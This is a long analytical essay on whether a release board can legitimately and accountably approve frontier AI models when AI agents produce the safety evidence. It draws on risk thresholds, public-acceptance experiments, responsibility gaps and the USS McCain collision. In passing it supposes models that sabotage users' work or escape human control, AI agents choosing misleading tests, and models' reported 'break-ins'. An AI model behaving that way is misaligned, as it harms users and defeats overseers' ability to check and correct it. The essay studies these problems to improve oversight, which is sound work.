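How much the release board shares this problem depends on what its members can judge. A member who can follow the experiments can give her own reasons for the decision. A member who can judge only how the company produced the evidence can still say, for example, that two independent teams reached the same result and that reviewers caught 80 per cent of planted errors. Outsiders can test those claims and argue about whether they are good enough. A member who can judge neither can cite only the report's favourable conclusion, which was there before she signed.

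Danaher might not accept reasons about how the evidence was made, because the public still couldn't examine its content. Abiri regards opacity as a defect in legitimacy, but thinks that when nobody can explain an individual output, there are credible substitutes for an explanation, such as stable published principles, short letters giving reasons for important decisions, and a predictable way to have a decision reconsidered. They differ partly because Abiri asks what would lead people to accept a decision, while Danaher asks what would entitle the decision-maker to make it.

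*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public, and that algorithms don't seem to be bound by such obligations in the relevant sense. On this view, if the board signs off on a decision and can't give the public an explanation it owes them, it breaks an obligation that an algorithm acting alone might not have had. Most people would probably see that as a reason to demand better explanations from boards, not to abolish them.

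### How courts and ministers rely on experts

Judges and ministers often rely on experts whose work they can't check, and most people don't regard their decisions as illegitimate for that reason. A judge who couldn't perform an operation may have to decide whether a surgeon performed it negligently. If that is acceptable, it's hard to see why a board should never rely on AI-produced evidence it can't follow.

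Danaher considers this reply. He accepts that deference to experts is already part of public decision-making, but calls it a compromise that we should probably overcome if we can. He also fears that data-mining will widen the gap between experts and everyone else until the compromise no longer works. This doesn't show that present reliance on experts is illegitimate. It does suggest that the reliance is acceptable only under certain conditions, and Yao's and Abiri's arguments point to four:

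- The decision-maker keeps control of the questions that expertise can't settle, such as what the decision is for and whose interests count.
- Other people are able to check the expert and have a reason to do so.
- The decision-maker can explain why she trusts this expert on this question.
- People affected by the decision can challenge it, and somebody has the power to reverse it.

In the surgeon's case, each side can call its own expert and question the other's. The judge gives reasons, and a higher court can overturn the ruling. A health minister who can't check an epidemiologist's model can ask a rival group for a second model. She has to defend her decision in public and can lose her job over it. Yao adds that preserving a few specialists isn't enough if the people affected have no practical way to get reasons or remedies.

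The release board could meet the first condition by deciding for itself what the release is meant to achieve. It could meet the third if its members knew how the company had tested its research agents. The second is harder, because there may be no human expert able to check the hardest parts of the evidence, and rival AI systems tend to make some of the same mistakes. The fourth depends mostly on the law. Without a right of appeal, the nurse can complain to the company but can't require anyone to answer her. The comparison with courts and ministers therefore supports some reliance on AI-produced evidence, but gives little support to a company that relies on evidence nobody can check and hears no appeals.

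### Whether human approval makes people more accepting

In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) build on an experiment that two of them ran in April 2019. In that experiment, 572 members of a German volunteer panel each read about one of three ways to divide the European Union's annual budget: politicians decided alone, an algorithm decided alone, or an algorithm made proposals that politicians then passed. Participants rated the arrangement on scales from 1 to 5. The table gives differences in points on those scales, with an asterisk where the difference could be due to chance.

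| What people rated | Algorithm alone, compared with politicians alone | Algorithm plus politicians, compared with politicians alone | Gain from adding politicians to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' say in the decision | −0.49 | −0.26 | +0.23 |
| Fairness and suitability of the process | −0.35 | −0.07* | +0.28 |
| Likelihood of achieving the budget's goals | −0.22 | −0.08* | +0.14* |
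| Acceptance of the decision | −0.35 | +0.03* | +0.37 |

The last column gives the closest estimate of a signature's effect, because it compares an algorithm whose proposals need human approval with one that acts alone. Approval by politicians raised three of the four ratings by roughly a quarter to a third of a point. It made up for all of the algorithm's disadvantage in acceptance and about four-fifths in fairness, but less than half in how much say people thought citizens had.

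The experiment didn't vary how carefully the politicians checked the algorithm's proposals, so it can't show whether people would give a thorough review more credit than a cursory one. Participants raised their ratings without being able to tell which kind of review had taken place. The panel was also unrepresentative, as 59 per cent of participants had been through higher education.

In the 2026 experiment, researchers asked 1,205 German citizens about choosing sites for wind turbines, either by politicians alone or by politicians with AI support. People thought politicians alone gave citizens slightly more say, but the researchers detected no difference in the perceived quality of the process or its results. Presenting the energy supply as a security threat made no statistically significant difference to these comparisons. Because AI never decided alone, the study could measure what people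 think is lost when AI supports a human decision, but not what they think is gained when a human approves an AI's decision. Lünich and colleagues cite other studies with mixed results. In one, people thought complex decisions were fairer when humans and algorithms made them together than when either made them alone. In another, people rated human decisions higher than joint ones.

The approval of a company board might reassure people less than the approval of elected politicians, but neither experiment tested this. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay on Huq's article, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to calls for decisions by AI. If that happened, a board's signature would reassure people less, but the board's right to decide would not change.

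Formal procedure can win acceptance even for harsh policies. Abiri cites a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which legal form made even online censorship seem more legitimate, without independent courts or guaranteed rights behind it. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", where an organisation wins trust by publishing policies and setting up review boards that change little in practice.

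### False assurance

Too much trust in a signature can calm critics, make researchers less careful and reduce spending on other safeguards. Even a modest loss of care can cancel the board's benefit. Suppose that, without a board, 2 per cent of the models proposed for release with a favourable report are dangerous. A board that refuses half of the dangerous ones cuts the share that gets through to 1 per cent of all proposals. But if the board's presence makes researchers careless and the share of dangerous proposals doubles to 4 per cent, 2 per cent get through, as before. In general, the benefit disappears once the share of dangerous proposals reaches *p* / (1 − *d*), where *p* is the original share and *d* is the board's detection rate. For a board that catches only 20 per cent of dangerous models, this happens at 2.5 per cent, so a smaller loss of care is enough to cancel the benefit of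 a weaker board. This calculation leaves out any safe models the board refuses, which would reduce its benefit further.

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms make people feel safe about using flawed systems. He cites *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, in sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning about the tool and relied on judges' discretion. Green thinks this eased the court's worries without fixing their cause. The court also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green objects that the tool has no use if it isn't allowed to affect sentences, and that if it does affect them, a warning isn't enough protection.

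Officials can use human review to promote an algorithm's accuracy while playing down its influence. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive. When critics objected, the service called it only a "second opinion" that staff would review. A developer could likewise tell customers that its AI researchers outperform people, then reassure regulators that people check the AI's work. Green adds that leaders can blame the reviewer if something goes wrong.

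He thinks that even excellent oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose. If police officers corrected every false match from a facial recognition system, opponents of mass surveillance would lose one of their most persuasive arguments, although the surveillance would continue. A good release board could have the same effect on people who think nobody should build such powerful models yet. They may be wrong, but the board's skill at judging reports doesn't settle whether the models should be built.

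Green supports the claim about false assurance with cases but doesn't measure the effect. The best test would compare similar organisations with and without a required approval, and record how carefully staff worked, how much the organisations spent on other safeguards and how strongly critics objected. Two experiments give some support to the idea that human involvement reassures people. Approval by politicians raised acceptance in the EU budget experiment, and people in the ETH Zurich experiment chose a statistical model more often when they could adjust its estimates. Neither study shows that approval makes testers careless or displaces better safeguards, so those claims remain plausible but unproven.

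### Approving the procedure before relying on it

Green doesn't propose simply removing the human reviewer. He wants agencies to justify the whole arrangement before they use it, in two stages.

In the first stage, the agency would write a report explaining why an algorithm should play any part in the decision. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the algorithm had passed rigorous and transparent tests, and that the decision didn't depend too heavily on human discretion. If it planned to rely on people to oversee the algorithm, it would need evidence that they could. Green suggests testing this oversight first with members of the public, because such experiments are quick, and then with the professionals who would do it. After that, the agency would keep monitoring their performance.

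In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or a democratically accountable body must approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. Green takes one model from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology. The council discusses each proposal at a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a version of the American notice-and-comment process, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule takes account of them.

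For the release board, this would mean the company couldn't present the board as a safeguard until it had tested whether the board caught planted errors. A public body would then approve or reject the procedure: who decides, what evidence they see and how often they have caught mistakes in tests. Citizens and their representatives could discuss a test result, such as 14 of 20 planted errors caught, far more easily than a 300-page report. Public approval of the procedure would also give the board some of the democratic authority it lacks, even when its members couldn't follow every experiment.

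Green designed his proposal for government agencies, which already answer to elected bodies, so a private developer would follow it only if a law required it or the company volunteered. He admits that properly involving the public in such decisions is still an open challenge. He also doesn't report whether the Cambridge ordinance has led to better decisions.

Public involvement can make results worse, as it did in Flint, Michigan. Huq describes how the city used a highly effective machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave up the tool under pressure from residents, went back to human judgement, and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents may have had good reasons to distrust the officials using the tool.

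### Safety through challenge and correction

A legitimate procedure might also make decisions safer indirectly. Officials who have to publish their reasons may think harder about them. Publication lets outsiders look for mistakes, and a right of appeal lets them force somebody to respond. Abiri wants appeals to go to an impartial reviewer, follow a published timetable and lead to changes in the rules as well as in individual decisions. His main aim is public acceptance, and he says that law can't replace safety. But a procedure that corrects faulty rules could also keep officials from repeating the same mistakes.

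Some cases support this. Huq describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one person looked into the result. Two corrections described earlier also began outside the organisation that made the mistake. The US Department of Labor disallowed Michigan's wage averaging, and events at OpenAI led Anthropic to discover its models' break-ins.

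In each case, someone corrected the error after re-examining a result or method that others had accepted. These cases support giving people outside the original decision the information and power to challenge it more than they support requiring a signature. But they were chosen after the fact, so they don't show how many errors went unchallenged or how often a challenge overturned a correct decision.

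All three corrections also came after the mistake had taken effect, which might be too late if a model could cause a catastrophe. Publicity can make a release safer only if outsiders have time to object before it happens. Anthropic's outside reviewers ordinarily comment after the executives have decided. A release board could instead publish its reasons a month in advance, show any dangerous details only to vetted reviewers, and answer serious objections in writing before signing. An outsider might then find a flaw that all five members had missed, if anyone outside the company could understand the evidence.

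## Who decides how much risk to accept

Giving outsiders a month to object won't help if nobody can understand the evidence. Another way to keep people involved is to have AI systems estimate how likely the model is to be dangerous and let people decide how much danger is acceptable. A board member who can't follow the experiments may still have a considered view on whether to accept a 2 per cent chance of disaster.

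Risk managers in other industries already separate estimating a risk from deciding how much risk to accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the standard process, in which an organisation estimates a risk ("risk analysis") and compares the estimate with a limit it set earlier ("risk evaluation"). If the estimate is too high, the organisation adds safeguards and estimates again. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An engineer can work out whether a new wing meets that limit, but technical knowledge of wings isn't enough to decide what the limit should be.

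### The release threshold

Let *p* be the estimated chance that the model is dangerous, given all the evidence. As before, *L* is the loss from releasing a dangerous model and *C* is the benefit lost by withholding a safe one. Compared with withholding the model, releasing it gains on average:

(1 − *p*) × *C* − *p* × *L*

This is above zero only if

*p* < *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *C* is 10 and *L* is 100, the limit is 10/110, or 9.1 per cent. If *L* is 1,000, it is 10/1,010, or 1.0 per cent. A board that receives an estimate of 2 per cent should approve the model in the first case, where release gains 7.8 on average, and refuse it in the second, where release loses 10.2. The AI systems could have done identical work in both cases. Approving at 2 per cent is a value judgement that a disaster would be less than 49 times as bad as losing the model's benefits.

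Part of *L* is factual, such as how many people would die, and AI systems could estimate that too. But they couldn't settle by measurement how many deaths would outweigh faster medical research, or how much the interests of future generations should count.

Regulators' limits on acceptable risk vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Differences in benefits may explain some of that range, but most regulators seem to have copied limits from elsewhere, and few have systematically compared costs with benefits.

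Frontier developers mostly set limits on what a model can do, without stating what probability of harm they would accept. Koessler and colleagues recommended relying mainly on these capability thresholds because risk estimates were too unreliable, but they wanted companies to use an explicit risk limit when setting the thresholds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much extra harm it expects, while OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, so a model could cross one and not the other. A board that approves a model because it stays below a capability threshold is relying on somebody's earlier decision about how much risk to accept, which that person may never have written down.

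If the board sets its risk limit in advance, a program can check each model's estimated risk against it. People would still make the value judgement, but they would make it when they set the limit and wouldn't need to sign off on each model. Two reasons to keep the sign-off are that benefits differ from model to model and that the risk estimates are unreliable. Because of that unreliability, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them. But the board would then have to judge how far to trust an estimate, and a board that can't judge the evidence would struggle to do that.

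### Value judgements inside the estimate

The proposal assumes that the estimate is free of value judgements. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that science can't avoid them. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously considered the question.

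One could reply that scientists should only report the probability and let others decide whether it is high enough. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one, so the same problem returns. This isn't entirely convincing, because a forecaster can give 2 per cent as her best guess without first deciding that the evidence for exactly 2 per cent is strong enough.

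Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, has counterparts much earlier in research, when scientists choose a method, label the data and interpret the results. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists re-examined its rat liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and the three evaluations gave different tumour counts. The seven experts in 1990 couldn't agree, so they voted. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count. Calling a doubtful growth harmless could endanger public health, while calling it cancer could lead to needless regulation.

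The same trade-off applies to AI systems that label safety results. A system that rarely raises false alarms tends to miss more real warnings, even if nobody chose that balance when training it.

### Three choices in an AI-run evaluation

Suppose AI agents are testing whether a model sabotages its users' work. Before the tests, there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. These invented figures illustrate how much the agents' choices can change *p*.

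The agents first have to decide what counts as a warning. Their grader sorts a model's behaviour into clear sabotage, borderline or harmless. Dangerous models get these results 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and safe ones 5, 25 and 70 per cent. This model's result is borderline. Suppose the board's limit for *p* is 9.1 per cent. If the agents count only clear sabotage as a warning, they report no warning, *p* is 4.5 per cent, and the board would approve the model. If they also count borderline results, they report a warning, *p* is 25 per cent, and the board would refuse it.

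The agents also choose which tests to run. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that evaluations can fail if they omit relevant abilities or assess parts separately when the danger comes from combining them. Suppose half of all dangerous models are dangerous on their own, and the rest only when connected to powerful tools. The agents test the model without tools. Their test catches 90 per cent of models that are dangerous on their own, none of the others, and never fails a safe model. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous on its own falls to 0.5 per cent, and a report covering only that danger would give that figure. But the total chance that the model is dangerous, with or without tools, is 5.8 per cent. Passing an equally good test with tools would reduce this to 1.1 per cent. Whether the second test is worth running depends on how bad it would be to miss the danger.

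Finally, the agents have to decide when to stop testing. Suppose they give the model repeated opportunities for sabotage, and a dangerous model takes one in every 100. If they stop after 100 opportunities without sabotage, *p* is 3.9 per cent. If they stop after 300, it is 0.5 per cent. With a limit of 1.0 per cent, the board would refuse the model after 100 and approve it after 300. Both figures depend on the assumed rate of sabotage. If a dangerous model takes only one opportunity in 1,000, *p* is still 7.6 per cent after 300 opportunities without sabotage. The dioxin study had a similar weakness, because 50 rats at each dose were too few to detect a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in 100.

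Careful reporting would help in the first example, as defenders of the proposal could point out. If the agents reported the result as borderline, *p* would be 11.8 per cent, whatever anyone thought about false alarms. Someone would still have to decide where "borderline" begins. In the other two examples, even an honest estimate wouldn't determine how much evidence to collect.

### Telling the estimators what to do

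The board could set limits and error tolerances before the tests. In the first example, a borderline result implies an 11.8 per cent chance of danger. The result should count as a warning if the limit is 9.1 per cent, but not if lowering *L* to 50 raises the limit to 16.7 per cent. The board can therefore decide how the grader should treat borderline results without reading them.

Like pass marks, risk limits set in advance are harder to relax afterwards, but Koessler and colleagues point out that they also give companies a stronger reason to produce low estimates. To counter this, a company could use outside assessors or give each assessor only part of the problem. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the chance that an attacker acquires the pathogen and another the chance that the attacker releases it.

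Rules can't anticipate everything. In the 1980s, toxicologists introduced a new system for classifying rat-liver abnormalities to make the evaluations clearer, but the seven pathologists still disagreed when they used it. Safety margins provide some protection, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes setting pass marks some distance short of the dangerous capability. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers often leave these margins out.

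The board could also ask for a range instead of a single number. It could then apply the test in Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee's *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), which is whether the action is still justified throughout the range. The paper is about AI judgements of individual people, but the test applies here too. If *p* lies between 0.5 and 7.6 per cent, release passes when the limit is 9.1 per cent and fails when it is 1.0 per cent. Requiring the worst figure in the range to pass is a cautious value judgement. It can also block almost everything, because an honest range may be very wide. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological risks, they found too little evidence to support any numerical limit.

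A third instruction is to report what would change the conclusion. In the last example, the agents assumed that a dangerous model takes 1 per cent of its opportunities for sabotage. If the true rate were below about 0.8 per cent, *p* would rise above the 1.0 per cent limit. A board member needs no technical knowledge to ask why the agents assumed 1 per cent rather than 0.7.

### Checking that they did it

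An approver who can't judge the evidence could use records to confirm when the company set the limit, how many attempts the agents made and whether they gave a range. But she couldn't tell whether the range was wide enough or whether the agents had left out the most important assumption.

As a check, the agents could analyse the same results twice, settling every doubtful choice in favour of caution the first time and in favour of release the second. If both estimates fell on the same side of the board's limit, those choices wouldn't affect the decision. Otherwise, the board would know that the decision depended on the agents' choices as well as its own limit. The check works only if the agents can identify the doubtful choices. A second AI system might find some that the first missed, but it could also miss the same ones.

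Dividing the work this way could therefore succeed if the approver can judge how the evidence was made. If she can't, she can still choose a limit, but she can't tell whether the number she compares with it is reliable. If a hidden assumption can move *p* from 0.5 to 7.6 per cent, it may matter more than her choice between a limit of 1 per cent and one of 5 per cent.

### Accepting risk on behalf of outsiders

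The release threshold adds up everybody's gains and losses, although different people may receive them. Suppose the company and its customers would get most of the benefit from a model, while outsiders would suffer most of the harm:

| Whose gains and losses count | Benefit lost by withholding a safe model | Loss from releasing a dangerous one | Limit on *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company and its customers | 8 | 10 | 44% |
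| Outsiders | 2 | 90 | 2.2% |
| Everyone | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |

Executives who considered only their company and its customers would approve a model with a 40 per cent chance of danger. If they counted everyone equally, they would still approve one with a 5 per cent chance, which outsiders would reject if asked. A larger total benefit may not justify imposing that risk on outsiders. Other industries sometimes add protections that don't depend on total benefit. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

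Trustees with no financial stake in the company have less reason than its executives to favour it, so they may set a fairer limit on risk. But the people at risk chose neither the trustees nor the executives.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk limits. Buhl and colleagues say that regulators typically set the objectives of a safety case, and that if a developer chooses its own, reviewers should assess that choice too. Regulators can also consult the public, as American nuclear regulators did. However, the American nuclear limits cover people living within 1 mile or 50 miles of a power plant, while a frontier model could harm people anywhere, including people a national regulator doesn't answer to.

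The public could also debate the limit directly. Some regulators have instead inferred what people will accept from the risks they take in daily life, such as driving. That is a poor guide here, because drivers choose to drive and benefit from it. Laws in California and New York settle part of the question by defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. But neither law sets a probability above which a developer must withhold a model, so developers still decide what probability is acceptable.

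### When competitors impose the same risk

Anthropic's policy allows its approvers to consider how much danger its models add beyond what competitors' models already pose. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, with *C* at 10 and *L* at 1,000. The limit is 1.0 per cent, so the company should refuse to release it. But if competitors' models would cause nine-tenths of the loss anyway, releasing this one adds only 100 to the loss. The limit then rises to 9.1 per cent, and the company can approve the release.

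Competitors' models would also provide much of the benefit. If they provided nine-tenths of it, *C* would fall to 1 and the limit would return to 1.0 per cent. The argument holds only if competitors would replace more of the harm than of the benefit. Anthropic has a reason to think they would. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it argues that if it fell behind, it would lose the ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic may be right, but it is judging the value of its own success.

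The harm competitors would cause anyway depends on the type of danger. A terrorist who can't use one company's model may use another's. But a model that escapes human control adds a separate danger. If five companies each release a model with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6 per cent. If one of them doesn't release its model, the chance falls by 1.8 percentage points to 7.8 per cent, which is almost the full 2 points that company would remove if it had no competitors.

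Koessler and colleagues warn that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. All five could correctly conclude that their own model adds little risk, yet together expose the public to a risk that nobody has accepted on its behalf. They also note that it is unclear whether the existing risk should include a company's own earlier models. If it does, a company could add one percentage point of risk with each of ten releases and call each increase small.

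When a Risk Report relies heavily on this argument, the extra approval by Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust involves more people, but outsiders chose none of them. Williams and Freund were mostly critical of the policy at first, but came to think it was better for Anthropic to be open about competitive pressure than to keep a promise to pause that it wouldn't follow. They value the reports because they also cover models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead. But they expect a pause would provoke more reaction than a report in which Anthropic admits the risk is unacceptably high and still defends release. They also argue that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

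Anterola and colleagues propose minimum standards for every company and a shared way to measure whether a model meets them. A regulator applying one limit to all five companies would have to count the whole loss of 1,000, because refusing all five models would prevent all of it. If the combined benefit were still 10, a 2 per cent chance of danger would be too high. The argument that someone else would release a similar model anyway would then apply only to companies outside the regulator's reach.

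## Sign-off as a way of holding someone accountable

A limit on risk does little good if nobody has to answer for exceeding it. Suppose the hypothetical board accepts a 2 per cent chance of disaster, releases the model, and the disaster happens. Investigators can at least see from the signatures whom to question. A signature could serve that purpose without making disaster less likely, though many people would say it does both, because people take more care over decisions they may have to answer for.

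### Accountability, liability and blame

Accountability requires an actor to explain a decision to a body that can question and judge it. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, calls that body a forum, which might be a court, a parliament or an auditor. Bovens adds that the actor must face possible consequences, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and a body other than the forum may impose them.

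A signature only identifies who would have to answer for a decision. If the company files the board's record and no outsider can ask about it, the board isn't accountable to the public, however many people signed. Publishing the reasons wouldn't be enough either, because no particular reader would have the job of examining them. Anthropic's two executives do have a forum inside the company, since they send their decisions to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outside the company, METR has questioned a Risk Report and judged it publicly, but the only consequence METR can cause is embarrassment.

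Legal liability means the law can make a person or company pay compensation or face a penalty. Moral blame is the judgement that somebody did wrong and deserves criticism. Liability, blame and accountability can each exist without the others. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even if nobody there was careless. A minister may have to explain to parliament a mistake made by an official she has never met. A researcher who hides a bad result is to blame even if no court or committee ever hears of it.

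### What the approver controls and knows

On the usual view, a person is to blame for a harm only if she had some control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. A board that can't judge the evidence has control in one sense, because it could have refused to sign off. But it couldn't have blocked only the dangerous models, because their reports look the same to its members as the reports on safe ones.

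Knowledge is harder to assess. A member who couldn't judge the evidence didn't know that this model was dangerous and couldn't have found out by reading more, but she did know that she couldn't judge the evidence. If she signed a statement that it was sound, she is to blame for vouching for it without grounds. She would be equally to blame if the model had turned out to be safe, so she is at fault for how she signed, not for the error that caused the disaster. A more honest statement would say that she accepted a reported risk of 2 per cent on evidence she couldn't assess. Outsiders could then ask why she thought that was good enough.

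Hill uses the term "formation–authorisation gap" for the difference between the grounds a decision needs and those that the person authorising it can understand and challenge. He argues that the gap can be fairly small even when an AI system's reasoning is opaque, as long as validation results, known limits and uncertainties reach the approver in a form she can use. It can be large even when the system is easy to explain, if somebody removes the caveats before the evidence reaches her. It is therefore fair to blame an approver who could have asked how the company tested its research agents and didn't. If she couldn't have understood the answer, she is to blame for little more than agreeing to do the job.

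### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in the use of machines that learn. Makers and operators can't fully predict or control what these machines will do, so it seems unfair to blame those people for the results, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, add that a complex organisation around an opaque machine makes it even harder to work out who was responsible. Both problems arise in AI-produced safety research. If an agent chose a misleading test, the engineers who trained it may not have foreseen the choice, and the people who used the result may never have learned of it.

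A required signature seems to close the accountability gap because it always names someone. Chiodo and colleagues agree that responsibility is easier to assign when a person only accepts or rejects a finished output. When a person and a machine exchange many questions and answers, outsiders can see more of how they reached the result but find it harder to tell whose contribution caused a failure. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable. For release boards, it means that blame is easiest to assign where the approver contributed least. Only the board member who read the summary signed the release, although a researcher who worked with the agents for six months had far more chance to prevent the error.

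When a system fails, the person who signed off may take the blame because she was nearest to the failure, even though she had little power to prevent it. This protects the reputation of the technology. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares her role to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish thinks this can happen by accident or by design.

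One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that attention stayed on them and moved away from the people who had designed the controls, run the plant and regulated it.

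Requiring a signature makes it less likely that nobody answers for the harm (a responsibility gap), but more likely that the wrong person does (a crumple zone).

### The USS John S. McCain

A naval accident shows how hard it can be to tell a scapegoat from someone who deserves blame. On August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

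Miller, Rose and colleagues at ProPublica reconstructed the accident in 2019. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had ordered one sailor to steer and another to control the speed. During the handover, somebody unintentionally moved the steering to the second sailor's station too. When the wheel did nothing, the first sailor called out that he had lost steering. The second sailor then slowed only one of the ship's two propellers, without noticing that they were no longer linked, and the ship swung harder to the left.

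The touch-screen navigation system normally required both sailors to confirm a transfer of steering. Sanchez had switched it to a backup mode that did not require this confirmation, because months of false alarms had made him distrust the automated functions. Miller and colleagues report that the danger of this mode was not clear to him, or even to the Navy. The ship's copy of the manual was three years out of date.

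Sanchez pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. According to the U.S. Navy's *Special and General Courts-Martial Results for May 2018* (2018), the judge reprimanded him and docked his pay by $2,000 a month for three months. Chief Jeffery Butler, who was responsible for training the sailors at the controls, pleaded guilty to the same offence and lost a rank. He had not been on the bridge. USNI News' *Senior Enlisted USS McCain Sailor Pleads Guilty to Dereliction Charge in Collision* (2018) reports his testimony that his own training on the system consisted of a tutorial lasting about an hour and the technical manuals. He had asked for technicians to come and help, but none came.

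*Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the report by the civilian US transport safety board (NTSB), gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and inadequate procedures. The board's detailed findings, reprinted by PassageMaker, add that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely, and that the bridge's written procedures didn't explain how to transfer control between stations. The Navy disciplined several admirals in charge of the fleet, but Miller and colleagues found that nobody responsible for developing or installing the navigation system had faced any known consequences. A Navy spokesman told them that the accident had no single cause, and pointed to complacency and overconfidence among the crew.

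Butler fits Elish's description better than Sanchez does. He had to teach a system that nobody had properly taught him, and he couldn't make the technicians come, although he told the court that he could have done more. Sanchez made important choices himself. He rejected advice to put extra crew on watch, and he split the controls in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. The safety board also found that the crew could probably have avoided the collision by pressing one emergency button. It was reasonable to hold him responsible, but it seems unfair that the people with the most control over the system's design were held least accountable.

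A release board could end up in Butler's position if the company briefed its members for an hour, ignored their requests for outside experts and then named them as responsible for safety. Blaming them for a failure might also distract the company from its cause. The Navy did act on the cause. It issued new instructions to its destroyers and planned to put physical throttles on new ships and 32 existing ones. Those changes came from investigating why the crew had made mistakes, which the Navy could have done without prosecuting anyone.

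### What a penalty can change

Even if individuals sometimes take unfair blame, the threat of it might still keep the rest of us safe. Bovens notes that people who expect a forum to judge them often change their plans in advance. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on what they can change.

Suppose a signer gains 1 by approving a model, perhaps in pay or in standing with her colleagues, and loses *B* if it causes harm. She gains nothing by refusing. She estimates that each model she receives has a 2 per cent chance of causing harm. If *B* is 40, her expected loss from signing is 0.8, less than her gain of 1, so she signs. If *B* is 100, her expected loss is 2, so she refuses. Her decision switches at a *B* of 50, where her expected loss equals her gain.

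If she can't tell one favourable report from another, she will treat them all alike. At a penalty of 40 she signs every report, and at 100 she refuses every one. The higher penalty raises both her detection rate and her false refusal rate from zero to 100 per cent. No penalty will get her to refuse only the dangerous models, because extra effort doesn't help her tell them from the safe ones.

A penalty can still correct her attitude to risk. She signs only when the chance of harm is below 1/*B*, while the limit that counts everyone's gains and losses is *C* / (*C* + *L*), with *C* and *L* as before. The two limits are the same if

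*B* = (*C* + *L*) / *C*

With *C* at 10 and *L* at 100, the right penalty is 11 times the signer's gain from signing, and she will refuse any model whose estimated risk is above 9.1 per cent. With *L* at 1,000, the right penalty is 101 times her gain. Without the penalty, a signer whose bonus depends on a release would accept far too much risk, so the penalty could improve safety. But she still has to get the risk estimate from somewhere, and if a report gives 2 per cent when a careful analysis would have given 25, she will act on the lower figure.

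The penalty also has to be believable. If she thinks there is only a one in four chance that anybody would trace a disaster to her decision, a penalty of 100 deters her no more than a certain penalty of 25, and she signs. Penalties are also limited, because a person has little to lose beyond her job, her savings and her freedom. The harm from a frontier model has no such limit, so for the worst disasters the penalty may be far too small compared with what she gains by signing.

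### A signer who can get better evidence

A real signer might have options besides signing or refusing, the only two considered so far. She could demand further tests, hire independent reviewers, or agree to release the model only to a small group of users. Liability would give her a reason to do these things even if she couldn't understand any of the report herself.

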